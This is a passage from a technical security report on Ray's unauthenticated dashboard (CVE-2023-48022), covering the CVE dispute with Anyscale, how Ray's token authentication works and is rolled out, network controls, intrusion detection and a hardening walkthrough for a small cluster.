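Anyscale's concern that a login would give users false confidence is more persuasive, since a team with a password may take less care over its firewall. But network isolation can also give false confidence, as it did for vLLM operators who entered a private address and got a public port. Oligo Security also reports that Anyscale regarded the missing check as technical debt, and that adding it would be complex and might break existing programs. That is an understandable reason for delay, but it fits poorly with the claim that nothing was wrong.

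#### The documentation

Ray's security page was clear, but critics reply that few people read it. Oligo's direct evidence for this is thin, because it doesn't state how many of the experts it spoke to didn't know about the Jobs API. The hundreds of compromised clusters are stronger evidence that many owners either didn't see the warning or didn't act on it. Ray's documentation was also inconsistent, because the setup in its Kubernetes guide bound the dashboard to every network interface.

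Oligo doesn't excuse operators, however. It advises them to read the documentation and writes that "The technical burden of securing open source is yours".

#### The operator's error

Anyscale's best point is that Ray listens only on loopback when someone starts it directly on a machine, so outsiders can't reach it unless somebody changes a setting. But the change often came from someone else's template, and the operator who copied the template may never have seen the setting.

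Defaults also matter because some operators will always make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 teams run Ray and 2 percent misconfigure their firewall. Without a login, 200 clusters are open to strangers. If the login is on by default and one in twenty of those teams has turned it off, the same firewall mistakes leave only ten clusters open.

After the ShadowRay attacks became public, Anyscale released a tool to help operators check their clusters for open ports, according to Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, a summary of the company's announcement. The tool was useful mainly to teams that already suspected a problem.

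### How the CVE catalogue decides

The catalogue's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", which both sides can cite. Ray's explicit policy lets anyone on the network run code, so a stranger's job doesn't violate it. But almost every cluster owner has an implicit policy that strangers may not use the cluster.

Organizations called numbering authorities assign CVE numbers. Many are software makers, and these normally decide first on reports about their own products. The maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, writes in daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute* that there have been "No more bogus CVEs" since the project became an authority.

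Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal to higher levels of the program. Under a policy the CVE Program (2022) adopted, an entry can stay published with a "disputed" tag if a researcher and a maintainer contradict each other and the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The tag doesn't indicate which of them is right.

CVE entries are rarely disputed or rejected after publication. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by a member of the CVE Board, counted about 40,000 entries with 2025 numbers. In early January 2026, 120 of them were tagged as disputed. Authorities had rejected another 85 after publication and 18 more after a dispute.

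Since August 2024, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) have recommended treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. They also recommend not treating well-documented changes that an authorized user makes to a default as vulnerabilities. A CNA can depart from either recommendation.

### Similar reports with different outcomes

| Entry | Subject | Maintainers' position | Outcome |
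|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-48022 | Ray's missing login | Intended behavior | Disputed |
| CVE-2025-34351 | Ray's new login, off by default | Not a vulnerability | Rejected |
| CVE-2024-5480 | Functions sent through PyTorch's RPC | Intended for internal use | Rejected |
| CVE-2024-7804 | Pickles sent through PyTorch's RPC | Intended for internal use | Advisory withdrawn |
| CVE-2024-48063 | Pickles sent through PyTorch's RemoteModule | Intended for internal use | Disputed |
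| CVE-2025-47277 | vLLM's transfer service | Accepted and fixed | Accepted |
| CVE-2024-10190 and CVE-2026-31234 | Horovod's coordination servers | No known objection | Accepted |

The three PyTorch reports concern parts of the same mechanism but had three different outcomes. OSV's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024) lists the entry as published in June 2024 and withdrawn on October 1. GitLab marks its advisory for CVE-2024-7804 as withdrawn because it describes "known functionality", but still gives it a severity of 9.8 and says no solution is available. Debian notes that CVE-2024-48063 should probably be rejected like CVE-2024-5480 and that someone has contacted MITRE, the organization that administers the CVE program, but the entry remained published as disputed. If intended behavior is enough to disqualify a report, all three should have been rejected.

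#### A test based on the documentation

Many of these decisions are consistent with the principle that a flaw is a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it even when the operator has followed the documentation. The vLLM flaw qualifies because the operator had entered a private address as instructed. CVE-2025-62593, the browser attack on Ray, also qualifies because it worked against a dashboard on loopback. The Ray project published an advisory for that flaw even though it disputed that the missing login was a vulnerability.

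The PyTorch reports fail the test because an attacker has to reach ports that PyTorch reserves for internal use. PyTorch also has a better defense than Ray under the rule on defaults, since RPC runs only if a program starts it. But the rejected entry also covered version 1.13.1, whose packaged security policy lacked the warning, though other pages may have included one.

The Horovod flaws are harder to explain this way. An attacker needs access to the job's network, much as with PyTorch's RPC, yet both reports were accepted into the catalogue. Horovod's maintainers had largely stopped working on the project, so there may have been nobody to dispute the reports.

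A case from outside machine learning supports the same conclusion. CIRCL's *CWE-1188* includes a 2022 entry for Apache CouchDB, a database whose default installation let an attacker become an administrator without logging in. CouchDB's documentation had always recommended a firewall, so its maintainers could have made Anyscale's argument, but they accepted the report and listed version 3.2.2 as the first unaffected release.

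Under the rules, if a maker calls something a vulnerability, the numbering authorities should agree. The rules contain no instruction for when a maker denies that something is a vulnerability, but in practice a denial can also decide the outcome, as it did for CVE-2025-34351.

### The rejection of CVE-2025-34351

According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-34351*, security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh argued that the login token in Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, was an incomplete fix because it was off by default. VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE numbers, published the complaint as a new CVE entry. Its advisory, *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, gave it a severity of 9.3.

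CVE-2025-34351 was published on November 27 and rejected on December 2 at MITRE's request (OpenCVE, 2025). NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) states that the entry did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". On December 9, VulnCheck added that the entry also conflicted with an existing one, CVE-2023-48022.

The argument from the vendor's security model is hard to reconcile with the rules in force at the time. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* still recommended treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities and made no exception for defaults the vendor had documented. MITRE was free to depart from a recommendation, but the short public explanation doesn't mention the rule.

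The objection about duplication is stronger, because the rules allow an authority to keep using the old number if a fix leaves part of a problem unsolved. But the old entry is a poor substitute. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) names only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. It mentions version 2.52.0 only to say that customers can choose to use a token, so someone running that version without one could easily conclude that the entry does not apply. NVD also lists the wrong weakness type, server-side request forgery, which describes the log proxy flaw. This may be left over from when Bishop Fox had the two numbers swapped.

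#### New rules in 2026

The CVE Program has since changed its rule on defaults. In the proposal *Vulnerability determination for insecure default configurations*, zmanion argued that "insecure" was too subjective and suggested asking whether a default would surprise users. The proposal also raised the concern that makers might choose worse designs to avoid a CVE entry.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, partly adopt this idea. An authority may now decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. But the authority should still treat a default as a vulnerability if the default surprises users or allows direct exploitation.

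Ray's optional login could fall under both provisions. Its documentation describes the risk, although Oligo's conversations with experts cast doubt on whether the risk was widely known. An attacker could also exploit the default directly by submitting a job. As in 2025, the rules recommend assigning a CVE number when an authority can't reach a clear decision. But the 2025 rules had no exception for well-documented defaults, so an authority would now have firmer grounds for rejecting a similar report. The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions, and CVE-2025-34351 remains rejected.

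### What the label changes for operators

Oligo calls CVE-2023-48022 a "shadow vulnerability", one that attackers can exploit but ordinary scanners do not report. These scanners compare a team's installed software with a database of known flaws. In early 2024, OSV's database did not contain this CVE, and Oligo found that many scanners ignored disputed entries. The gap was real, though Oligo benefits from drawing attention to what other scanners miss because it sells software that monitors running programs.

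OSV now lists *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) with a flag that marks it as disputed, and whether a team sees a warning depends on how its scanner handles that flag. A flaw with this flag may still have a fix. OSV's *CVE-2023-48023* (2023) has the same flag, although Anyscale fixed the log proxy in 2023. GitLab's database still contains the rejected CVE-2025-34351. Two teams with the same version of Ray can therefore get different warnings from different scanners.

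Even a scanner that reported the missing login would have had limited value before November 2025. Operators had no fixed version to install, and a scanner that checks only version numbers would have issued the same critical warning for an isolated cluster as for one open to the internet. But some owners would at least have learned from the warning that the dashboard could run code.

An accepted entry usually also clarifies who has to act. For CVE-2025-62593, the Ray project wrote a fix, operators had a version to install, and CISA eventually set federal agencies a deadline. For the missing login, Anyscale held the operator responsible, but the operator may have relied on a template whose author had no formal duty to either. Oligo notified many of the affected companies itself.

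### Anyscale's decision to require a login

Two years after Anyscale declined to call the missing login a bug, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), a post on the company's blog, called it "a missing layer". Saglam wrote that relying on the network was sufficient in trusted environments but not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted clusters. Saglam also wrote that the login would initially be "opt-out", which normally means on unless someone turns it off. It was actually off by default, so a reader could have upgraded and wrongly believed that the cluster was protected.

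Ray is turning the login on by default in stages. According to its documentation, version 2.59 does this for local clusters, but a head node started by hand without a token still runs unprotected and only logs a warning. Version 2.61 extends the login to all clusters, and a head node without a token will not start unless the operator has explicitly disabled the login.

The change supports the critics' view that Ray's defaults contributed to the exposure. Existing users have to give every machine and client the same token before they upgrade. Anyscale would have little reason to impose that work if it thought operators could reliably protect their clusters through network settings alone.

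Anyscale's addition of a login does not settle whether the earlier versions had a vulnerability. The company had promised a login while denying, in the same statement, that one was necessary, and it described the feature as an additional layer of defense. A maker can improve a product without accepting that the old version was defective. The 2026 CVE rules recommend that authorities agree there was a vulnerability when a maker changes a default "to address a Vulnerability", but they leave open whether Anyscale's change does that.

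The new default makes responsibility clearer for future clusters. Version 2.61 requires a login unless someone disables it, in which case the head node logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code. The CVE rules recommend against treating such a documented change as a vulnerability. Anyscale's argument about operator error is much stronger for clusters where the login has been disabled, unless a template did this without the operator's knowledge.

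## Login tokens, network isolation and detection

Ray's login uses a secret token shared by every machine and user in a cluster. The token stops outsiders from submitting jobs but doesn't limit what its holders can run. PyTorch's store, Horovod's coordination servers and TensorFlow's server have no such login, so their users depend on controls outside the framework. Ray's developers recommend the same controls for clusters that use a token.

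### How Ray makes, sends and checks the token

Suppose a team sets up the login on its four machines:

1. Someone creates the token on the head node with a short command. A script that starts its own cluster on a single machine creates one automatically, but a head node started by hand never does.
2. Ray saves the token as plain text in a file in the user's home directory.
3. The team copies the file to the other three machines and to every laptop that submits jobs. A token created on one of those machines would not match the cluster's.
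4. When a program contacts the cluster, Ray's software adds the token to the request, in an HTTP header or the equivalent field of a gRPC message.
5. The receiving service compares it with the token that the cluster started with. According to Ray's *Token Authentication*, a design document, the web services answer a missing token with error 401 and a wrong one with error 403.

Ray's Kubernetes guide uses 32 random bytes for tokens that operators make themselves. That allows 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the token.

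Ray looks for the token first in an environment variable, then in a file named by a second variable, and finally in the default file. If the file the operator names is empty or unreadable, Ray stops instead of trying the default file. Ray's developers recommend files because other code can read environment variables, and the ShadowRay attackers found many passwords there. Yet KubeRay passes its shared token to every Ray container as an environment variable. Using a file adds little protection once an attacker's job is running, because a job under Ray's own account can usually read the file too.

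Users enter the token in the dashboard once, and the browser keeps it in a cookie for up to 30 days. Scripts can't read this cookie, and the browser doesn't send it with requests from other sites. A DNS rebinding page wouldn't get it either, because browsers store cookies by host name and the attacker's page has a different host name from the dashboard.

The token check covers Ray's internal services as well as the dashboard, the Jobs API and Ray Client. Saglam lists one exemption, for some connections between processes on the same machine. Services in Ray's C++ code inherit the check, but developers have to add it by hand to each new web service. If they forget, that service would accept requests without a token, even if the rest of the cluster required one.

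#### When two sides disagree

Problems arise when one machine has the wrong token or a different login setting. Ray's development documentation gives these results for version 2.61:

| Cluster | Machine or program that connects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Login on | Same token | Works |
| Login on | Different token | The cluster rejects it |
| Login on | No token | It fails before connecting |
| Login on | Login off | The cluster rejects it for lack of a token |
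| Login off | Login on | The cluster rejects it |
| Login off | Login off | Works |

In the fifth row, an open cluster rejects a connection that carries a token instead of ignoring the token, so users find out that a cluster they believed to be protected has no login. The rejection can also cause trouble for a team that has turned off Ray's login and put a proxy in front of the dashboard. If the proxy adds its own login header to the requests it forwards, Ray rejects them until the team removes the header or turns on token login.

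### The rollout from 2.52 to 2.61

| Ray version | Release | Login |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52.0 | November 2025 | Off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.59.0 | October 2, 2026 | On for a cluster that a script starts on its own machine; on for a head node started by hand only if Ray finds a token |
| 2.61 | Not yet out on November 29, 2026 | On for every cluster unless the operator turns it off |

piwheels' *ray*, a list of releases, dates 2.52.0 to November 21, 2025, while Saglam's later post gives November 26. The date for 2.59.0 comes from pepy.tech's *ray*. On November 29, 2026, the newest version on PyPI, the index from which most people install Python packages, was 2.60.1.

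In Ray 2.59, if an operator starts a head node by hand and Ray finds no token, the cluster starts without a login and only logs a warning. Operators could easily miss the warning because the other machines join and jobs run as before. If Ray does find a token, the head node requires it, but worker nodes ignore their own copies and can't join the cluster until the operator sets RAY_AUTH_MODE to "token" on each of them. An operator in a hurry may respond to the resulting errors by turning the login off.

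The same start command can turn the login on or leave it off. On a workstation, an old test script may have left a token in the home directory, which turns the login on. A new container usually has no such file, so its login stays off unless the template supplies a token. Containers also often need the dashboard to listen on 0.0.0.0, which is risky without a login. Version 2.61 does not start the head node in this case.

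Many clusters will probably run without the new defaults for some time. Eight versions between 2.53.0 and 2.58.0, all of which leave the login off by default, accounted for about 53 percent of Ray downloads in the quarter when 2.59.0 came out, according to pepy.tech. These figures are a rough guide to what people run, because they include automated tests and 2.59.0 was available for only part of the quarter.

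### What the token leaves open

Ray checks for a valid token but doesn't limit what its holder can do, so anyone with the token has full control of the cluster. Because everyone uses the same token, it doesn't show who submitted or deleted a job.

The token never expires and can't be changed while the cluster is running. If someone leaves the team or loses a laptop, the team has to stop the cluster, replace the token on every machine and restart. They may put this off during a training run that lasts several weeks.

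Anyone who records a single unencrypted HTTP request can read the token. Ray's TLS doesn't cover HTTP, so the dashboard and the Jobs API need a separate encrypted tunnel or proxy.

#### Tokens on Kubernetes

When the operator adds an authentication setting to the cluster's description, KubeRay generates a random token, stores it in a Kubernetes Secret (a record for passwords and keys) and gives it to every Ray container. According to Anyscale's *Introducing KubeRay v1.6 and v1.7* (2026), KubeRay has done this since version 1.5.1, and operators have been able to supply their own Secret since version 1.6. Anyone with permission to read the Secret can control the Ray cluster.

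With Ray 2.55 and KubeRay 1.6 or later, a team can replace the shared token with individual logins. Each person uses their own Kubernetes credential, and Ray checks with Kubernetes whether that person has the ray:write permission on that cluster. The operator can withdraw one person's permission without affecting anyone else, although this can take up to five minutes to take effect because Ray caches accepted credentials.

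This adds authorization, but only for the cluster as a whole. Ray cannot let someone view logs without also letting them run code. A malicious job might also copy the credential that Ray's own processes use, because Kubernetes places it in the containers where the job runs.

### Controls outside the framework

Ray's security policy describes the token as an addition to network isolation, not an alternative. Saglam points out that every machine and service inside the network boundary is effectively allowed to submit work, and advises operators to draw that boundary as tightly as the workload permits.

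#### Binding to a private address

If Ray's dashboard listens only on loopback or a private address, attackers like those behind ShadowRay can't connect to it directly from the internet. But listening on loopback did not protect against CVE-2025-62593, in which the developer's own browser made the connection.

Other services are harder to restrict. In *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a thread on Ray's forum, a user with two network interfaces configured Ray to use only one and got errors. PyTorch's TCPStore ignores the address setting, so vLLM's security guide recommends protecting it with a firewall.

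#### Firewall rules

Training jobs choose some of their ports at random, so it's easier to restrict traffic by source than by port. A firewall rule can allow the job's own machines to reach each other on any port and block all other machines. Most cloud firewalls accept a group of machines as the source, so the operator doesn't have to rewrite the rule when a machine joins the group.

Such a rule would have blocked outsiders from reaching vLLM's transfer service, which listened on a public address in CVE-2025-47277. It would not protect a team from CVE-2026-41486, a flaw in how Ray Data opens Parquet files, because the team itself loads the harmful file.

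#### Separate networks for tenants

ReDMArk showed that an attacker inside a shared network could forge RDMA packets and break other users' connections. If each tenant (a customer or team that should not have access to another's work) has a separate network, an attacker in one cannot send those packets to another. InfiniBand partitions separate tenants less strongly because their machines still share the same equipment.

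In the attack on Google's hosted Ray, a user with read-only rights opened a root shell through Google's web console. Separate networks would not have stopped this, because the attack didn't need a connection from a neighboring machine. Tenants also need separate clusters, because Ray doesn't isolate jobs within a cluster.

#### Kubernetes network policies

By default, programs in one Kubernetes cluster can usually connect to each other. A network policy restricts these connections. KubeRay 1.7 can create a policy for each Ray cluster that blocks incoming traffic, outgoing traffic or both, with exceptions that the operator lists, such as for a monitoring program that needs to collect readings from the head node. The feature is in alpha and off by default.

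A network policy has no effect if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce it, so an operator should try a forbidden connection and check that it fails.

A handwritten network policy could have kept other programs in the same Kubernetes cluster from reaching LMCache's vulnerable port (CVE-2026-105192). But a KubeRay policy would not have stopped ShadowRay 2.0 spreading from the head node to the workers, because KubeRay never blocks traffic within a Ray cluster.

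Some commercial platforms turn these controls on by default. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes OpenShift AI 3.0, which automatically gives every Ray cluster a network policy, mutual TLS and a dashboard behind the platform's own login. Operators of open-source KubeRay can set up much the same protection themselves if they know the settings exist.

#### Proxies and tunnels

An authenticating proxy is a web server that sits in front of the dashboard and forwards requests only from people who have logged in. An SSH tunnel gives similar protection without a new server. SSH forwards traffic from port 8265 on the researcher's laptop to the head node over an encrypted connection, so the dashboard can stay on loopback. Ray has a command that sets up such a tunnel, and Kubernetes has its own port-forwarding command.

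Keeping such a tunnel would have blocked the 2020 attacks on Kubeflow dashboards with public addresses.

A tunnel does not stop the browser attack on versions of Ray before 2.52.0. While the tunnel is open, the remote dashboard appears on the laptop's loopback address at port 8265, where the malicious page sends its job, so the page could start a program on the cluster instead of the laptop. Requiring a token or using a current version of Ray prevents this.

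A proxy in front of the dashboard doesn't cover Ray Client or the dashboard agents, so their ports still need a firewall.

#### Cloud credentials with few rights

Training machines often have a cloud role, an identity that lets their programs use the owner's cloud account. If that role had been limited to reading one dataset and writing checkpoints to one folder, Bishop Fox's attack through the log proxy would have exposed that data but not the rest of the account.

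Limited credentials do not stop SANSAR or any other miner, because mining needs only the processors. An intruder can also destroy anything the job has permission to change. Letting the job add checkpoints but not delete or replace old ones limits this damage.

### Checking for open ports

After the first ShadowRay attacks, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports can be reached from the internet. It runs a small task on every machine to collect the ports that Ray uses. Each machine sends its list to a server on the internet, which tries to connect to those ports at the address the list came from. In a sample result from Ray, the tool finds port 8265 open on one machine in a cluster of 26.

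The outside server makes the test more useful than a list of binding addresses, because only a real connection shows whether the firewall works. *Add ray check-open-ports cli* (Yao, 2024) later added the test to Ray as a command.

Anyscale's announcement warns that neither result is conclusive:

- "Open" means that something accepted a connection. The tool doesn't check whether it was Ray or whether it required a login.
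- "No open ports" means that the server failed to connect to the ports and address it tried. If a router forwards a different outside port to the dashboard, the tool misses it. It can also miss exposed containers, whose internal port numbers may differ from those on the host.

The test also doesn't cover attackers who are already on the company network. A team can run its own copy of the server on the office network to see which ports an office computer can reach. This also avoids sending a list of addresses and open ports to Anyscale, which may keep the information.

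The operator can test the login by submitting a harmless job without a token, which the cluster should reject with a 401 error. The test takes a few seconds and would reveal the 2.59 case in which the cluster starts without a login.

### Looking for intruders

#### Job history

In Ray's job history, unfamiliar commands, long encoded strings and jobs that download scripts from unknown accounts are worth investigating.

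An attacker with access to the Jobs API can delete jobs, and the job history may not include commands typed into a reverse shell, so a clean history is weak evidence that nothing happened. A copy of the logs outside the cluster is harder to alter. KubeRay's History Server, a beta feature in version 1.7, sends logs and events to cloud storage, where they remain after the cluster is gone. Before that version, it didn't work properly with Ray's login, so teams had to choose one or the other. The cluster's own account should not be able to delete from that storage, or an attacker could remove the copy too.

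#### Outgoing traffic

Most known attacks on Ray clusters needed outgoing connections, for example to download a miner or open a reverse shell. A training job usually needs to reach only a few destinations, such as a storage service and a copy of the Python package index. A firewall can allow those and block all other outgoing connections.

Blocking known bad addresses is much less effective than allowing connections only to permitted destinations. The internet company Akamai analyzed a miner, used against servers running Ollama, that hid its traffic in a peer-to-peer network, in which many ordinary machines pass messages along. Blocking one address or domain does little against such a network, while a list of permitted destinations would stop the miner from connecting to any of those machines.

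Such a list has two common gaps. The first is GitHub, which a team may need for its own code but which the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers also used. The second is DNS. Wiz notes that the attackers' test jobs could report back through a DNS lookup as well as a web request, so the attackers would still learn that their code had run on a machine that blocks web traffic but can look up any host name. The team can close this gap by limiting which names the machines may look up.

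#### GPU use measured from outside

Attackers like those behind SANSAR can falsify a machine's GPU readings, so the operator needs a reading that software on the machine can't change, such as the server's power draw measured at its power strip.

Suppose a server has eight GPUs that each draw 400 watts while mining, for a total of 3,200 watts. SANSAR reports a random value between 100 and 200 watts for each GPU, so the reported total is between 800 and 1,600 watts. An operator who knows how much power the rest of the server normally uses would find at least 1,600 watts unaccounted for.

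Customers who rent machines usually can't see a power meter, but they can check whether training steps take longer than in earlier runs of the same job, because a miner takes processor time that the job needs. On an idle machine there is no job to slow down, so outgoing traffic might be the only sign of a miner.

An alarm for very high use may also miss the miners. According to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, they typically used about 60 percent of capacity, which would not trigger an alarm set at 90 percent. It makes more sense to compare use with the job schedule and investigate any machine that stays busy when no job should be running.

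### Hardening a cluster of three machines

Suppose a team rents three cloud machines with public addresses and runs Ray 2.50.1 on them. Its template binds the dashboard to 0.0.0.0, the firewall admits any source, and the machines' cloud role can manage the whole account. After a month, the port checker reports that port 8265 is open. The team then works through these steps:

| Step | Change | Remaining risk |
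|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block all incoming traffic except SSH from the team's own addresses | An intruder may keep an existing connection or open a new one from inside |
| 2 | Copy the job history and disks for investigation, shut down the machines, and replace every password, key and cloud credential they held | The team can't recover copied data, and the intruder may have used the old credentials elsewhere in the account |
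| 3 | Build new machines with Ray 2.60.1 on a separate network, without public addresses; keep the dashboard on loopback and use an SSH tunnel | Anyone who gets onto one of the three machines can submit jobs |
| 4 | Create a token, copy it to all machines and laptops, and turn on the login | Every holder has full control, and a listener inside the network can copy the token |
| 5 | Turn on Ray's TLS between the machines | PyTorch's store still has no login, and gradients may still travel unencrypted |
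| 6 | Limit the cloud role to reading the dataset and adding checkpoints | An intruder can still copy the dataset or mine cryptocurrency |
| 7 | Allow outgoing traffic only to the storage service and a package mirror; send logs to a separate account | A harmful package or data file can still run code, and an intruder may send data through a permitted service |

The team changes the firewall first because that takes minutes, while adding a login requires an upgrade and a restart. The team must also rebuild the machines before creating the token, because an intruder who still has root access, as some attackers did after ShadowRay 2.0, could read the new token from its file.

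The port checker becomes less informative in step 3 because machines without public addresses usually reach the internet through a shared gateway, so the checker's server tries to connect to the gateway instead of the machines. The team should also test from another machine in its own cloud account, where the next intruder might start.

In step 4, with version 2.60.1, the token must exist before the head node starts, or the cluster starts without authentication. The two worker nodes also need RAY_AUTH_MODE. A test job submitted without a token should fail.

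If five people submit jobs, the token is now on three machines and five laptops. Each laptop probably also holds the SSH key for the tunnel, so a thief who can unlock one gets past both controls. A passphrase on the SSH key makes this harder. After a theft, the team can immediately remove that laptop's key from the machines to keep the thief out, then restart the cluster with a new token at a convenient time.
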